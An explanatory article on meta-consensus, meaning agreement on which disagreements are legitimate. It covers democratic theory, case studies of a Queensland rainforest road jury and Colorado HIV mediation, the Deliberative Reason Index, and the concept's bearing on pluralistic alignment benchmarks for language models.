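# Meta-consensus: agreeing on which disagreements are legitimate, in politics, AI alignment and sentience policy

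## Agreeing on which disagreements are legitimate

Meta-consensus is agreement on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate in a dispute, among people who still disagree about which are right. For example, two neighbours may fight over a planned housing estate because one wants affordable homes and the other wants open fields, yet each can accept that the other's concern is legitimate. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer developed the idea for democratic politics in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), and the philosopher Jonathan Birch has since applied it to disputes about which beings can feel pleasure and pain.

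Dryzek and Niemeyer wanted to settle a dispute in democratic theory. Deliberative democrats hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from public reasoning among the people who must live with it, and many of them treat consensus as the test of that reasoning. Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Pluralists distrust this standard. Iris Marion Young argued that appeals to the common good tend to present the interests of powerful people as everyone's, and that asking disadvantaged people to set aside their particular grievances also excludes the personal stories through which they often make their case. Chantal Mouffe called the pursuit of a universal rational consensus the real threat to democracy, because talk of rationality can conceal violence.

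Dryzek and Niemeyer welcome continued disagreement at what they call the simple level, which covers people's own values, beliefs and preferences. They seek consensus one level up, about which values, beliefs and preferences deserve a place in the debate.

### Values, beliefs and preferences

Building on the social theorist Jon Elster, they split a political position into a value, a belief about how a policy would affect that value, and a preference for one policy over others. People can agree or disagree about each part separately, and each kind of agreement has a corresponding kind of meta-consensus. The last column of the table uses the example of three siblings deciding on care for their ageing father.

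| Kind | Consensus at the simple level | Meta-consensus | Example of the meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Agreement on which value should come first | Recognition that the disputed values are legitimate | One sibling puts safety first and another puts independence first; each grants that the other's concern counts |
| Epistemic | Agreement on what a policy will do | Acceptance that the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant | They differ on whether he would fall if he lived alone, and each finds the other's guess reasonable |
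| Preference | Agreement on what to do | Agreement on which options are acceptable, or on how the choice among them is structured | They want different arrangements, but all rule out leaving him without help |

Normative meta-consensus may already be common. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the psychologist Milton Rokeach's finding that people largely accept the same basic values in the abstract but rank them differently. If so, deliberation often only needs to reveal an agreement that partisans have obscured. They give the example of James Watt, a former US Secretary of the Interior, who once distinguished between Americans and environmentalists, as if a strong concern for nature excluded a person from the national debate.

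Epistemic meta-consensus requires each side to accept that the other's beliefs are both credible and relevant, since a credible belief can still have no bearing on the issue. For example, residents near a polluted site may report illnesses that epidemiological studies fail to confirm. Officials and residents reach this meta-consensus when each side accepts the other's evidence as a reasonable basis for belief. They can then discuss precautions instead of ridiculing each other's methods. On genetic modification, by contrast, Dryzek and Niemeyer see a wide gap between the kinds of knowledge that supporters and opponents will listen to.

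The structural half of preference meta-consensus draws on voting theory. Suppose the siblings are choosing between a visiting carer (A), a move to a daughter's house (B) and a care home (C). The eldest ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the youngest C, A, B. By two votes to one, the siblings prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of voting then picks the result. If the siblings vote on A against B first, C wins the final vote, and if they start with B against C, A wins.

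Suppose that all three agree that the amount of supervision is what matters, and that it rises from A through B to C. A ranking is "single-peaked" on that line if options fall in rank as one moves away from the favourite in either direction. The youngest's ranking fails because it puts A above B, although B is closer to C, the favourite. If the youngest instead ranked C, B, A, as someone who wanted the most supervision would, B would beat both rivals by two votes to one. Duncan Black showed decades ago that such cycles cannot arise when everyone's ranking is single-peaked on a shared line. The political theorist Christian List applied the idea of meta-level agreement to a shared dimension of this sort. Dryzek and Niemeyer later widened it to cover values and beliefs, limits on the acceptable options, and other structures, such as the discovery that a long list of options reduces to a choice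 between two.

### How it differs from Rawls and Sunstein

John Rawls offered the best-known way to reconcile pluralism with consensus. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious, moral or ideological doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Jeremy Waldron illustrates this with religious toleration. A Christian may support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, a secular follower of Locke because force cannot change a belief, a Kantian for the sake of autonomy, and a follower of Mill for the free play of ideas.

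Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that Waldron's "so on" cannot extend his list very far. Everyone on the list is some kind of liberal and reaches toleration by a broadly liberal, individualist route. Rawls also defines a reasonable person as someone committed to basic liberal principles, so reasonable people unsurprisingly converge on a liberal conception of justice. Waldron himself doubts that the four routes lead to the same toleration, and expects them to give different answers in the hard cases where people need the principle most. Relying on liberal premises is less damaging to Rawls than it would be to a theory of everyday disputes, because he asks for agreement only on society's basic institutions. But his approach still offers little to people who reject liberalism.

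The structural difference between overlapping consensus and normative meta-consensus matters more than the complaint about liberals. An overlapping consensus is agreement at the simple level, on principles that everyone holds. Normative meta-consensus requires no such principles, because a person can recognise a value as legitimate in a dispute without finding any counterpart to it in their own doctrine.

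Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" are agreements on what to do among people whose reasons differ, as when a pacifist and a budget hawk vote together against a weapons programme. A meta-consensus can do the reverse, settling which reasons count while leaving the decision open. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that Sunstein's agreements happen and resemble what professional mediators produce, but object that he offers no general principles for the dialogue that should lead to one. They argue that the parties in mediation first reach a normative meta-consensus, coming to see each other's concerns as legitimate, and then find a settlement they can live with.

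### Why agonists need a boundary too

Agonists are harder to persuade of meta-consensus, because they think that deep conflict is a permanent part of politics and that democracy should keep it civil without trying to dissolve it. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) distinguishes an "enemy", whom one tries to destroy, from an "adversary", whose ideas one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, with no prospect of a rational resolution. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus".

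Dryzek and Niemeyer read the line between adversary and enemy as already marking the boundary of a normative meta-consensus, with adversaries inside it and enemies outside. Mouffe nearly concedes this. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, an essay in the magazine Electra, she reserves the category of enemy for those who reject the conflictual consensus, and says that democracy cannot avoid the question of where pluralism ends.

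From Mouffe, Young and two other critics of consensus, William Connolly and David Schlosberg, Dryzek and Niemeyer gather a picture of the attitude that pluralists want citizens to bring to politics. They then condense the demands on content into seven tests. A value may enter the meta-consensus to the degree that it

1. is not dogmatic (from Connolly);
2. does not feed on resentment (Connolly);
3. does not deny the identity of others;
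4. is more than a private, self-regarding desire (Young);
5. does not entail the subordination of others (Mouffe);
6. does not lapse into a relativism that refuses to recognise an opposing "other" against whom a group defines itself (Mouffe);
7. does not rest on a claim to superior rationality (Mouffe).

Few real agreements would pass all of these tests. Dryzek and Niemeyer say that a Colorado agreement on HIV policy, whose parties included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, passed only three, but they still think it valuable. The subordination test concerns what a value would require of other people, while the dogmatism and resentment tests concern how a person holds it. Thousands of people may hold the same value in different ways, so anyone who applied those last two tests to a whole movement would have to guess at motives.

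### What the authors concede

Dryzek and Niemeyer do not defend every meta-consensus. Every meta-consensus excludes something, and Dryzek and Niemeyer are content to exclude Nazi values, crackpot science and preferences for the suffering of others. They also warn against agreeing too early. If civil rights campaigners had accepted racist values as legitimate for the sake of dialogue, they would have weakened their own cause. Martin Luther King instead appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights, which his white Southern opponents also honoured, and so found common ground without conceding that racist values were legitimate.

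The boundary of legitimate disagreement can be too tight or too loose. They call it overspecified when a theorist sets its content in advance, and accuse Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson of this for deriving answers to particular policy disputes, including abortion, from a general ideal of reciprocity. An observer who decides for the participants which dimension the options lie on makes the same mistake, as does a forum that admits rival scientific views but scorns lay knowledge. They criticize agonists for underspecifying the boundary, because if it is always open, almost anything may count as a legitimate value or a credible claim.

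Manipulation can also create a boundary. Political leaders attach popular symbols such as freedom to the outcomes they want and unpopular ones to the outcomes they oppose, and the public then agrees about what is at stake because people have followed the same cue. One possible example comes from a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, in which researchers surveyed a group of citizens before and after they discussed the issue. Iain McLean, List and colleagues found that the participants' preferences were as well structured along a single dimension before deliberation as after it, which they attributed to the issue's prominence.

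Dryzek and Niemeyer consider another explanation equally plausible. Monarchists had joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in branding the proposed model, with its indirectly elected president, a "politician's republic". People already distrusted politicians, so they sorted the options from elitist to non-elitist. After deliberation, the rankings were just as structured, but the dominant dimension now ran from republican to monarchist. The poll cannot prove manipulation, but it shows why a count of single-peaked rankings is weak evidence of a reasoned meta-consensus, since a slogan can structure people's rankings as much as an argument can.

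Dryzek and Niemeyer propose excluding a factual claim from the epistemic meta-consensus if only partisans fund or carry out the science behind it. On climate change, they apply this filter both to sceptics financed by the fossil fuel industry and to the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental group whose science they call consistently alarmist. Residents who report illness near a polluted site pass the filter, despite having interests at stake, because they start from actual cases of disease, while the companies start from an interest and look for evidence. The distinction is sensible in clear cases, but it gives considerable power to whoever decides what a claimant started from.

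Dryzek and Niemeyer replace Cohen's criterion of legitimacy with their own, under which outcomes are legitimate to the degree that they are "structured by free and reasoned meta-consensus among individuals subject to them". Cohen asks whether everyone could agree to the outcome, while Dryzek and Niemeyer ask how far agreement on the terms of the debate shaped it. They accept a majority vote or a bargain as the way to decide. Legitimacy becomes a matter of degree and depends on an agreement that people have actually reached, whereas Cohen required only a hypothetical one. That makes evidence of the agreement much more important. Dryzek and Niemeyer also misquote Cohen's "equals" as "individuals", and their own criterion contains no explicit condition of equality, an awkward omission in an answer to critics who worry about power.

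### Objections

Agonists can accept that they need a boundary and still insist that nobody may ever close the argument over it. Mouffe holds that every social order carries traces of the exclusions that produced it, and denies that any public discussion is free of power, so she would expect even a "free and reasoned" boundary to reflect power and exclusion. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that the boundary should stay provisional in conflicts of identity. They reject this for other conflicts, because a group that can reopen the terms of debate at any moment will struggle to decide anything. Their case also requires only that terms that emerge from relatively uncoerced talk are better than terms that come from symbolic politics, even if neither is free of power.

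Two later works narrow the gap further. Andrew Knops (2012) treats agonism as the moment of difference within a longer deliberative process that moves from more partial to less partial consensus. *The Uneasy Alliance between Consensus and Democracy* (2015) argues that agonists cannot reject consensus entirely without contradicting their own pluralism, and that consensus comes in degrees. On either view, a boundary between legitimate and illegitimate disagreement can guide a decision and still be open to later challenge.

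In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello (2012) argue that a "provisional and contestable" meta-agreement is not enough for pluralism. They say pluralism means different worldviews existing at the same time, which a single shared worldview does not provide even if it may change later. They mainly criticize the single-peaked version of meta-agreement. For deliberation to produce single-peaked preferences, people must agree on what the choice is about, then on where each option lies along that dimension, and then rank the options accordingly.

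Ottonelli and Porello spell these steps out and find further requirements. A usable dimension needs an attractive word at each end, such as productivity and fairness, because nobody campaigns for "the least productive option". Everyone must treat the two as exact opposites, agree on what each word means, and share the same beliefs about what each policy would do. Anyone whose ranking does not fit this dimension looks irrational, though they may have had a different one in mind. Agreeing on the decision itself could be easier. For example, feminists and liberals have backed gender quotas in the name of equality despite having very different ideas of what equality means.

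Pavel Dufek's *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?* (2018) applies this argument to democratic theorists. They define democracy differently, apply different standards to it and disagree about the facts, so their theories could not all be ranked along a single dimension. A meta-consensus would make the discipline less diverse. The argument is persuasive about theorists but less so about citizens, who seldom need to rank whole theories of democracy. Dufek also accepts that even theorists can find a common dimension for one discussion of one issue.

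Dufek also equates the shared factual beliefs in Ottonelli and Porello's argument with the epistemic meta-consensus of 2006. This takes the objection too far, because people can find a rival's belief credible without sharing it. The argument therefore applies to preference meta-consensus in its single-peaked form, but largely not to the recognition of values or the acceptance of beliefs. Dryzek and Niemeyer did contribute to the confusion. When they explain how a shared dimension arises in their main case, a dispute over a rainforest road, they rely on people agreeing about what the road causes, which is agreement at the simple level. The point about words also still holds, because two parties who both call "equality" legitimate but mean different things by it may have recognised the same word without recognising each other's value.

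In *The consensus paradox*, Henrik Friberg-Fernros and Johan Karlsson Schaffer argue that successful deliberation can make later deliberation worse, because once people agree, they stop producing new arguments, forget the old ones, and hesitate to dissent. Suppose a parliament bans abortion by consensus on the ground that the embryo has human status. Years later it must decide on embryo research, which depends on the same premise, but it has not examined that premise since the ban. The paper presents this effect as a hypothesis and proposes experiments with groups that meet twice, but reports no test.

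Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer mainly criticise simple consensus, since people under a meta-consensus still disagree and keep arguing. But they think the criticism also applies to some modified ideals, including meta-consensus, and on one point they are clearly right. Dryzek and Niemeyer see a benefit of epistemic meta-consensus in not having to debate fundamentals every time someone makes a claim. Skipping those debates is also how a group forgets why it drew the boundary of legitimate disagreement where it did. The proposed remedies, including devil's advocates, judicial review, whistleblowing and civil disobedience, would work for a boundary as well as for a policy, and they give the agonists' demand for contestability a practical form.

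Michael Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, objects to making consensus the aim of deliberation. He argues that consensus, like sleep, comes only to people who are attending to something else. If agreement were all that deliberators wanted, any point of agreement would do, and they would have no reason to argue over which is best. They should aim at well-founded beliefs and let agreement follow where it can. He explicitly applies this to meta-consensus, citing the follow-up paper by Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), *The Ends of Deliberation*, which presents meta-consensus as an outcome that authentic deliberation ought to produce. The objection applies less to the 2006 argument, in which a meta-consensus is judged by its content and by how people arrived at it. A facilitator who sets out to produce one should still take the warning seriously, because the quickest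 way to get everyone to accept a boundary is to admit whatever claim the most stubborn participant insists on.

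## A rainforest road, HIV policy and citizens' assemblies

### The Bloomfield Track

Dryzek and Niemeyer take their main example from the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Queensland, Australia. Officially the road serves an isolated community, but tourists use it more. In 2000 twelve people spent four days considering what to do with the road as a citizens' jury, a small panel of lay people who hear evidence on a public question and discuss it. Before and after, they ranked five options: seal the road with bitumen, cover it in gravel, stabilize the steep slopes, leave it as it was, or close it and restore the land.

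Dryzek and Niemeyer sort opinion on the road into three groups.

| Group | Value put first | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | Needs of the local community | It benefits the community | Keep it open |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It can benefit the environment, for example if tourism wins support for conservation | Keep it open |

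Optimists and Preservationists share a priority but want opposite policies because they disagree about the road's effects. Optimists and Pragmatists want the same policy for different reasons. None of the three groups is hostile to either value, so all three share a normative meta-consensus.

In their 2007 follow-up, Niemeyer and Dryzek added a fourth group, the "Propitiatists", who put the environment first but hoped a better road would do less damage. They also changed the Optimists' first priority to the community. They had derived the groups statistically from how jurors sorted 42 statements about the road. The three-way table is therefore better read as an illustration than as a record of three factions on the jury.

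Before the jury met, the two main claims in the public argument were that soil washing off the track was killing the coral reefs below and that residents needed the track to get in and out. The jurors came to doubt both. On a scale from −4 to 4, their average agreement with the reef claim fell from 1.40 to −0.80, and with the access claim from 0.50 to −0.67. They gave weight to an existing inland route, and their environmental concern shifted to the building development that an open road would bring into the forest.

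The jurors also changed their rankings. At first, four favoured stabilizing the slopes, three favoured leaving the road alone, two favoured sealing it, two favoured closing it and one favoured gravel. At the end, seven favoured closing it, and eleven of the twelve ranked sealing it last. The Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, changed from stabilizing the slopes to closing the road.

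The jury moved towards closure at least partly because its members came to believe the same things about the road. They had accepted both values as legitimate before they started, although they came to see the two as less opposed. Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that the content of the epistemic meta-consensus changed, as one set of credible claims replaced another. But when jurors could rate the reef and access claims freely, all of them responded positively before the jury and negatively afterwards. By the 2006 definitions, that is simple agreement about the facts rather than meta-consensus.

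### Cycles and single-peaked rankings

A voting cycle like the siblings' could also arise over the road. Suppose one voter ranks the options close, status quo, seal; a second ranks them status quo, seal, close; and a third ranks them seal, close, status quo. No option is then a Condorcet winner. Only the third ranking is not single-peaked on a line from least to most vehicle access, because it puts both ends above the middle. If the third voter moved the status quo up to second place, the status quo would become the Condorcet winner.

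A ranking that puts both extremes above the middle can be coherent. One real juror initially ranked closure first and sealing second, which makes sense for someone mainly worried about soil reaching the reef, since a sealed surface might shed less soil than a dirt one. After the jury discounted the reef claim, the same juror's ranking fitted the access line. Deliberation can thus bring a ranking into line with the others by removing the reason for the original order, but an observer who had assumed from the start that access was the issue would have called the juror inconsistent.

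The jury's rankings fitted that line about as well before deliberation (nine of twelve jurors) as after it (ten), so Niemeyer and Dryzek argue instead that the jurors had reduced the five options to a choice between closing the road and the other four options. In support, they note that the jurors who reported a large change of mind were the ones who had switched sides on closure. The final rankings fit this account less well. Three of the five jurors who did not put closure first put it second, ahead of any work on the road, which is odd if the main divide was between an open road and a closed one.

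In the rankings that Niemeyer and Dryzek published, stabilizing the slopes already beat every other option before deliberation. It beat leaving the road alone by seven votes to five and the other options by more, so there was no cycle over the winner for deliberation to resolve. Cycles are a real danger, but this jury is not evidence that deliberation resolves them.

### HIV policy in Colorado

In Colorado the two sides did reject each other's values. A mediator named Hughes ran meetings, monthly at first and then weekly, where 60 to 70 people worked out advice for the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included people with AIDS, gay activists (some from the protest group ACT-UP), and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. In 1992 the state's voters had passed an initiative barring state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men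 and lesbians.

The two sides could not agree on what kind of problem AIDS was. One gay activist refused to move the plan forward until the group faced the need to treat it as a public health issue instead of a moral one. The Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue and believed that saying otherwise would encourage people to keep endangering themselves. From the start, everyone wanted less suffering and death, but that shared aim did not break the deadlock.

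As the meetings went on, each side realized it would not change the other's values. Their written agreement stated that where a community's members hold a range of moral perspectives, prevention methods "need to be appropriate to that range". The gay activists then accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit prevention material aimed at the gay community, though each side still found what it had accepted objectionable.

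After the agreement, the Christians still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection, and neither side accepted the other's identity as legitimate. When a later conversation about whether being gay is a lifestyle choice threatened to become a heated argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that people can recognize a value as legitimate in a policy debate without respecting the person who holds it. They also point out that a Christian may "hate the sin and love the sinner", but that this kind of respect doesn't make the sinner's views legitimate in the debate.

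The HIV case is Dryzek and Niemeyer's best example of meta-consensus across deep moral conflict, but it could also have been a truce. A person can sign a statement that prevention must suit people of different moral outlooks while thinking one of those outlooks wicked, and moral education in exchange for explicit leaflets looks much like a trade. They argue that shared interests had failed and that progress came only after a long confrontation with the other side's values. That sequence fits their account, but it would fit equally well if the two sides had learned that neither could win. They also say the agreement passes their test against subordination, but that is true only within HIV policy, given what the Christians still wanted from the law.

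### Turning the idea into a measurement

In Colorado, the main evidence of recognition is one sentence in a document and the reports of the mediator and another writer. In their 2007 paper, Niemeyer and Dryzek look for something researchers can count. They add a second ideal, inter-subjective rationality, which holds that people should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on values and beliefs.

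To test this on the road jury, they compared all 66 pairs of jurors. For each pair, they calculated how closely their sortings of the 42 statements matched and how closely their rankings of the five options matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They then checked whether pairs with similar reasons also had similar rankings. There was no such relationship before deliberation (r = −0.12), but there was a strong one afterwards (r = 0.75).

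Niemeyer and Dryzek's results suggest that the jurors already had opinions before deliberation but connected them to policy in different ways. They split the pairs of jurors to check whether the jurors had instead lacked real opinions beforehand. Pairs of Preservationists were modestly consistent before deliberation (0.26), and so were pairs with no Preservationist. The inconsistency was in the mixed pairs, whose figure rose from −0.27 to 0.75 after deliberation. But there were only 12 jurors. Each belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs, so one person's change of mind moves 11 points on the graph, and the data amount to much less than 66 separate observations.

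Niemeyer and Dryzek acknowledge that the measure works badly when a group agrees about nearly everything. If all the points cluster in one corner of the graph, strong agreement can produce a low score.

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) deals with this by asking how far each pair lies from perfect proportionality. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, plot each pair's agreement on considerations against its agreement on preferences. "Considerations" covers values, beliefs and experience, and a typical survey has 20 to 40 statements about them and fewer than ten policy options. They then measure each point's distance from the diagonal on which the two correlations are equal. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, prints the index as a formula:

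DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of |correlation of considerations − correlation of preferences|

Three invented people rank the five road options. Ana ranks them from closure down to sealing. Ben has the same ranking with the first two options swapped, and Cara has Ana's ranking in reverse.

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
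| Ana and Cara | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

The gaps add up to 1.1, so the score is 1 − (2 ÷ 3) × 1.1, or about 0.27. The score falls because Cara's ranking is further from the other two's than her reasons are, not simply because she disagrees with them.

Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, which is wrong for the formula as printed. Two people with identical considerations and opposite rankings have a gap of 2, so they score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. The three voters in the cycle above would score −2 if they shared identical considerations, because each pair of their rankings correlates at −0.5. The lowest possible score under the same assumption is −1.5 for a group of five, and approaches −1 only as groups grow, because many people cannot all hold rankings opposite to one another's.

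The geometry in *How Deliberation Happens* leaves the scale of the index open. The distance from the diagonal is the gap divided by the square root of two, so it puts groups in the same order as Flechtner's formula but doesn't determine the scale. The error has little practical effect, because every group score in the 2024 article falls between −0.07 and 0.67. The index also has two versions, which is a more practical concern because anyone comparing scores from two studies needs to know which version each used. The software package described in the *deliberr* manual (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) lets users choose between an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, and uses the adjusted one by default.

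### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to nineteen deliberative forums in Western countries, on subjects including genome editing, energy and a bridge in Fremantle. Seventeen consisted of lay citizens chosen by stratified random selection, and two of stakeholders. Participants filled in the survey privately before and after deliberating, and the analysis uses responses from 387 of the 722.

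The score rose in sixteen forums and fell in three. Eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test. Participation was associated with an average gain of about 0.11. The road jury had the largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, and Niemeyer and colleagues call it an extreme case.

Only two groups, both controls, answered the surveys without deliberating. One group's score rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45. The other's, in a study in Uppsala, Sweden, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. The two deliberating groups in that study rose from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. The group with the larger gain had worked out its own rules for discussion and done mindfulness exercises.

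This preparation, which Niemeyer and colleagues call group building, was the strongest predictor across the whole set. Each step up a five-step scale was associated with a score about 0.08 higher, and the benefit was greatest on complex topics. Expected influence on policy had no clear effect by itself, but on complex topics it went with lower scores, perhaps because people close to a decision start to bargain. These comparisons cover only sixteen forums, which differed in many other ways, so they are suggestive at best.

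Niemeyer and colleagues address the possibility that people simply conformed. They argue that pressure to agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons would lower the score, and that private surveys offer no reward for going along with the group. They grant that conformity on both reasons and policies would raise the score, but point out that pairs who kept disagreeing also moved closer to the diagonal. This is a good answer for Uppsala but a less convincing one for the road jury, where the change was mainly that people came to want the same thing. The average correlation between jurors' rankings rose from 0.13 to 0.72, while that between their considerations rose only from 0.45 to 0.52.

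In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, and left once they realized that their views would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved after the sceptics left. That may accurately describe the remaining group's reasoning, but it also means that a deliberative reason score can rise because dissenters walk out. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the score as evidence that a group has agreed to live with disagreement.

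### What a high score can hide

Flechtner treats the index as a measure of meta-consensus. The methods chapter *Deliberative reason index* describes it as measuring how far a group moves towards a shared understanding and takes all relevant considerations seriously, but the formula does not guarantee either.

Suppose half of a group wants the Bloomfield Track closed and the other half wants it sealed. Everyone within a camp sorts the statements and ranks the options identically, and the other camp's sorting and ranking are the exact reverse. Two people from the same camp then have a correlation of 1 on both the sorting and the ranking, and two people from opposite camps have a correlation of −1 on both, so the gap between the two correlations is 0 for every pair. The group scores 1, the maximum, even if each camp thinks that the other's concerns have no place in the debate. This result follows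 from the printed formula, not from data on any forum, but it shows that the index measures something narrower than the recognition that Dryzek and Niemeyer defined in 2006.

The same gap would have appeared in the Colorado dialogue. If the participants had ranked the policies they wanted, the two sides might have scored well before and after the meetings, because their reasons and their rankings would have been opposed each time. If they had ranked the package they agreed to, the score would probably have fallen, because people with opposed reasons would have given similar rankings. Neither result would have shown whether they had come to recognize each other's values. Niemeyer and Dryzek accept part of this, saying that inter-subjective rationality in its purest form rules out agreements on action among people whose reasons differ.

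*How Deliberation Happens* does not discuss the case of two hostile camps, but it suggests a reply. Niemeyer and colleagues put more weight on a rise in the score than on its level, and the score of two perfectly opposed camps would have no room to rise. They also argue that sectarian politics usually lowers the score because slogans separate people's preferences from their reasons, as they believe happened in the debate over the road before the jury met. That is plausible, and it makes the index useful for detecting muddled partisanship, but partisans who know exactly why they oppose each other would still score high.

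Flechtner adds a separate measure of how varied a group's views are, to identify groups that score well because their members held similar views from the start. It would not identify the hostile camps, because their views differ as much as two camps' views can.

The choice of survey statements also sets a boundary. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) explains that researchers compile the statements from interviews, media coverage and consultations, and that the score reflects only what they include. If they leave out a consideration that matters to some participants, those people's rankings will look unconnected to their reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer criticized observers who decide in advance which dimension a dispute is about, and whoever writes the statements has a similar power.

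Niemeyer and colleagues suggest combining the DRI with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores what people say for qualities such as justification and respect. That would catch open contempt, though polite people can still think their opponents' values illegitimate. A more direct test would be to ask participants whether each survey statement deserves a hearing, even if they reject it.

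## Meta-consensus in pluralistic alignment of AI

AI developers face a similar boundary problem. When someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, it can give one view, several or none. If it gives several, developers need some way to determine which ones to include. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

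A language model could show a user the legitimate disagreements, help a group reach a meta-consensus, or deliberate in people's place. The evidence so far supports limited use of models to show disagreement and to mediate between people, but counts against having them deliberate in people's place.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the field much of its vocabulary by separating three things that a pluralistic model might do.

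| Kind | What the model does | Example: the Bloomfield Track |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the cases for closing the road, leaving it alone and improving it |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Argues as a Preservationist when a user asks it to |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Recommends closure seven times in twelve, to match the jury's final first choices |

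The name "Overton-pluralistic" comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model needs a boundary around the reasonable answers, and so do the other kinds. Someone must decide which perspectives users may steer a model towards, and a model that copies a population's opinions will repeat a harmful opinion if it is common enough.

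Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of reasonable answers could lead to false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as a serious rival to a strong one.

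This is close to the question that meta-consensus addresses, but Sorensen and colleagues did not borrow from that work; they cite Rawls but neither Dryzek nor Niemeyer. Their window depends on evidence or on how many people hold a view, while a meta-consensus depends on whether the people who reject a view accept it as legitimate. In Colorado, the view of AIDS as a moral issue had plenty of supporters from the start, so a survey would have put it inside the window. The gay activists accepted it as a legitimate concern only after many meetings, if they ever did.

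One of their suggestions would narrow the gap. Researchers could survey people, group the answers, and then poll again on whether each answer is reasonable. That would be much like asking members of a citizens' assembly whether a statement they reject still deserves consideration.

A model can also narrow a debate without anyone choosing to exclude a view. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions and suit human preferences. For Google's Gemma, the distance between its distribution of answers and that of US survey respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match, and the distance rose in nearly every other comparison. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) also finds that current instruction tuning reduces pluralism, and offers a training method, Spectrum Tuning, that improves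 both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

### How tests of Overton pluralism set the boundary

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used people's votes to set the boundary. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who voted similarly. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and a model covers that viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4 out of 5.

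This method identified six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that satisfied only the people who wanted stricter laws (61 per cent) and those with a mixed position (5 per cent) would cover two of the six and score 0.33, because small groups count as much as large ones. The eight models averaged 0.39 across all questions. Even if each group were given whichever of the eight answers suited it best, the score would rise only to 0.69.

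These scores do not mean that models leave out most views, because someone can see their view listed beside five others and still not feel that the answer represents them. The votes also don't show whether people recognize a view they disagree with as legitimate, since a vote against a statement counts the same whether the voter respects it or thinks that nobody should say it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to be judged more slanted by people in that study (r = −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a correlation, but it makes sense to distinguish representing many viewpoints from seeming neutral, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

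Other tests take their reference views from different places:

- PluralEval, introduced in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers.
- *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses clusters of opinion in human reviews. With instructions to adopt different personas, Gemini 2.5 mentioned 98 per cent of the separate points that people raised, but every model covered far fewer of the ways in which people combined those points into a perspective.
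- Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover a list of perspectives that a machine had generated and people had reviewed. Before the training, they had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.
- *POW* (2025) maps the most extreme political positions that 28 models will express, so the boundary it finds is the models' own.

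The minimum of five is risky because some questions have only two or three reasonable answers, and the training would then reward padding. More generally, these methods are designed to collect the views that people or models express, not to find out whether opponents accept those views as legitimate.

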